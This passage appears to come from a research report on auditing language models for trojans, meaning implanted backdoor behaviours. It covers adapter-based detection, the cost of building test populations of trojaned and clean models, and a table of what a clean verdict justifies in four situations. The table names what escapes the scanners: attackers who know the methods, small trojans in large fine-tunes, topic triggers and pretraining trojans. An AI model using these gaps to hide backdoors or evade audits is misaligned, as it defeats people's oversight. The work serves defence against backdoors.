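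A builder who couldn't make 200 models may still be able to use these methods. Both teams had language models write most of the training data from a short description of each behaviour, so adding a new behaviour takes little of a person's time. Shenoy and colleagues have also released their adapters, models and data. Someone who suspects a fine-tune of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can therefore try their method without training anything, but would need to make enough clean fine-tunes to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

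The adapter is weaker on behaviours that its base model already had when the adapter was trained. With the adapter, the model reported two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after the adapter's training, and in 8% and 10% when they were present throughout. Without the adapter, the rate was 0%, so this is one of the few approaches here that offers any help against a trojan in the base model.

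### Four situations

Bob's options depend mostly on where the suspect model came from. If he doesn't know, he should first check whether it descends from a public base model. If it does, he can use the methods above.

Subtracting the base model can't reveal a trojan introduced in pretraining, but a builder can still make a small set of test models from a public checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did, for about $50 each.

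The costs in the table are the earlier estimates for models of about seven billion parameters.

| Situation | Feasible population | What a "clean" verdict would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a known base | About 200 adapters from 17 recipes, half of them matched clean controls, for about $15,000 | The adapter shows no sign of the kinds of trojan that the detector caught in held-out recipe tests. The verdict doesn't cover the base. |
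| Full fine-tune of a known base | The same number of fine-tunes at a similar price. For models of a trillion parameters, perhaps a dozen for testing, along with model diffing. | Neither the detector nor the comparison with the base found a suspicious change. An attacker who knew the methods, or a small trojan inside a large fine-tune, could still have escaped them. |
| Model of unknown origin, with no matching base | A few dozen trojaned and clean models on other bases, only to test scanners that query the suspect | The scanners found no fixed response or memorised trigger in the time allowed. Trojans with varied responses, or with a topic as the trigger, remain possible. |
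| Trojan from pretraining | About 100 pretraining runs for $16 million, or a small test set from a public checkpoint | The model didn't show the particular behaviours that Bob looked for, on the prompts he tried. This is hardly more than ordinary testing would tell him. |
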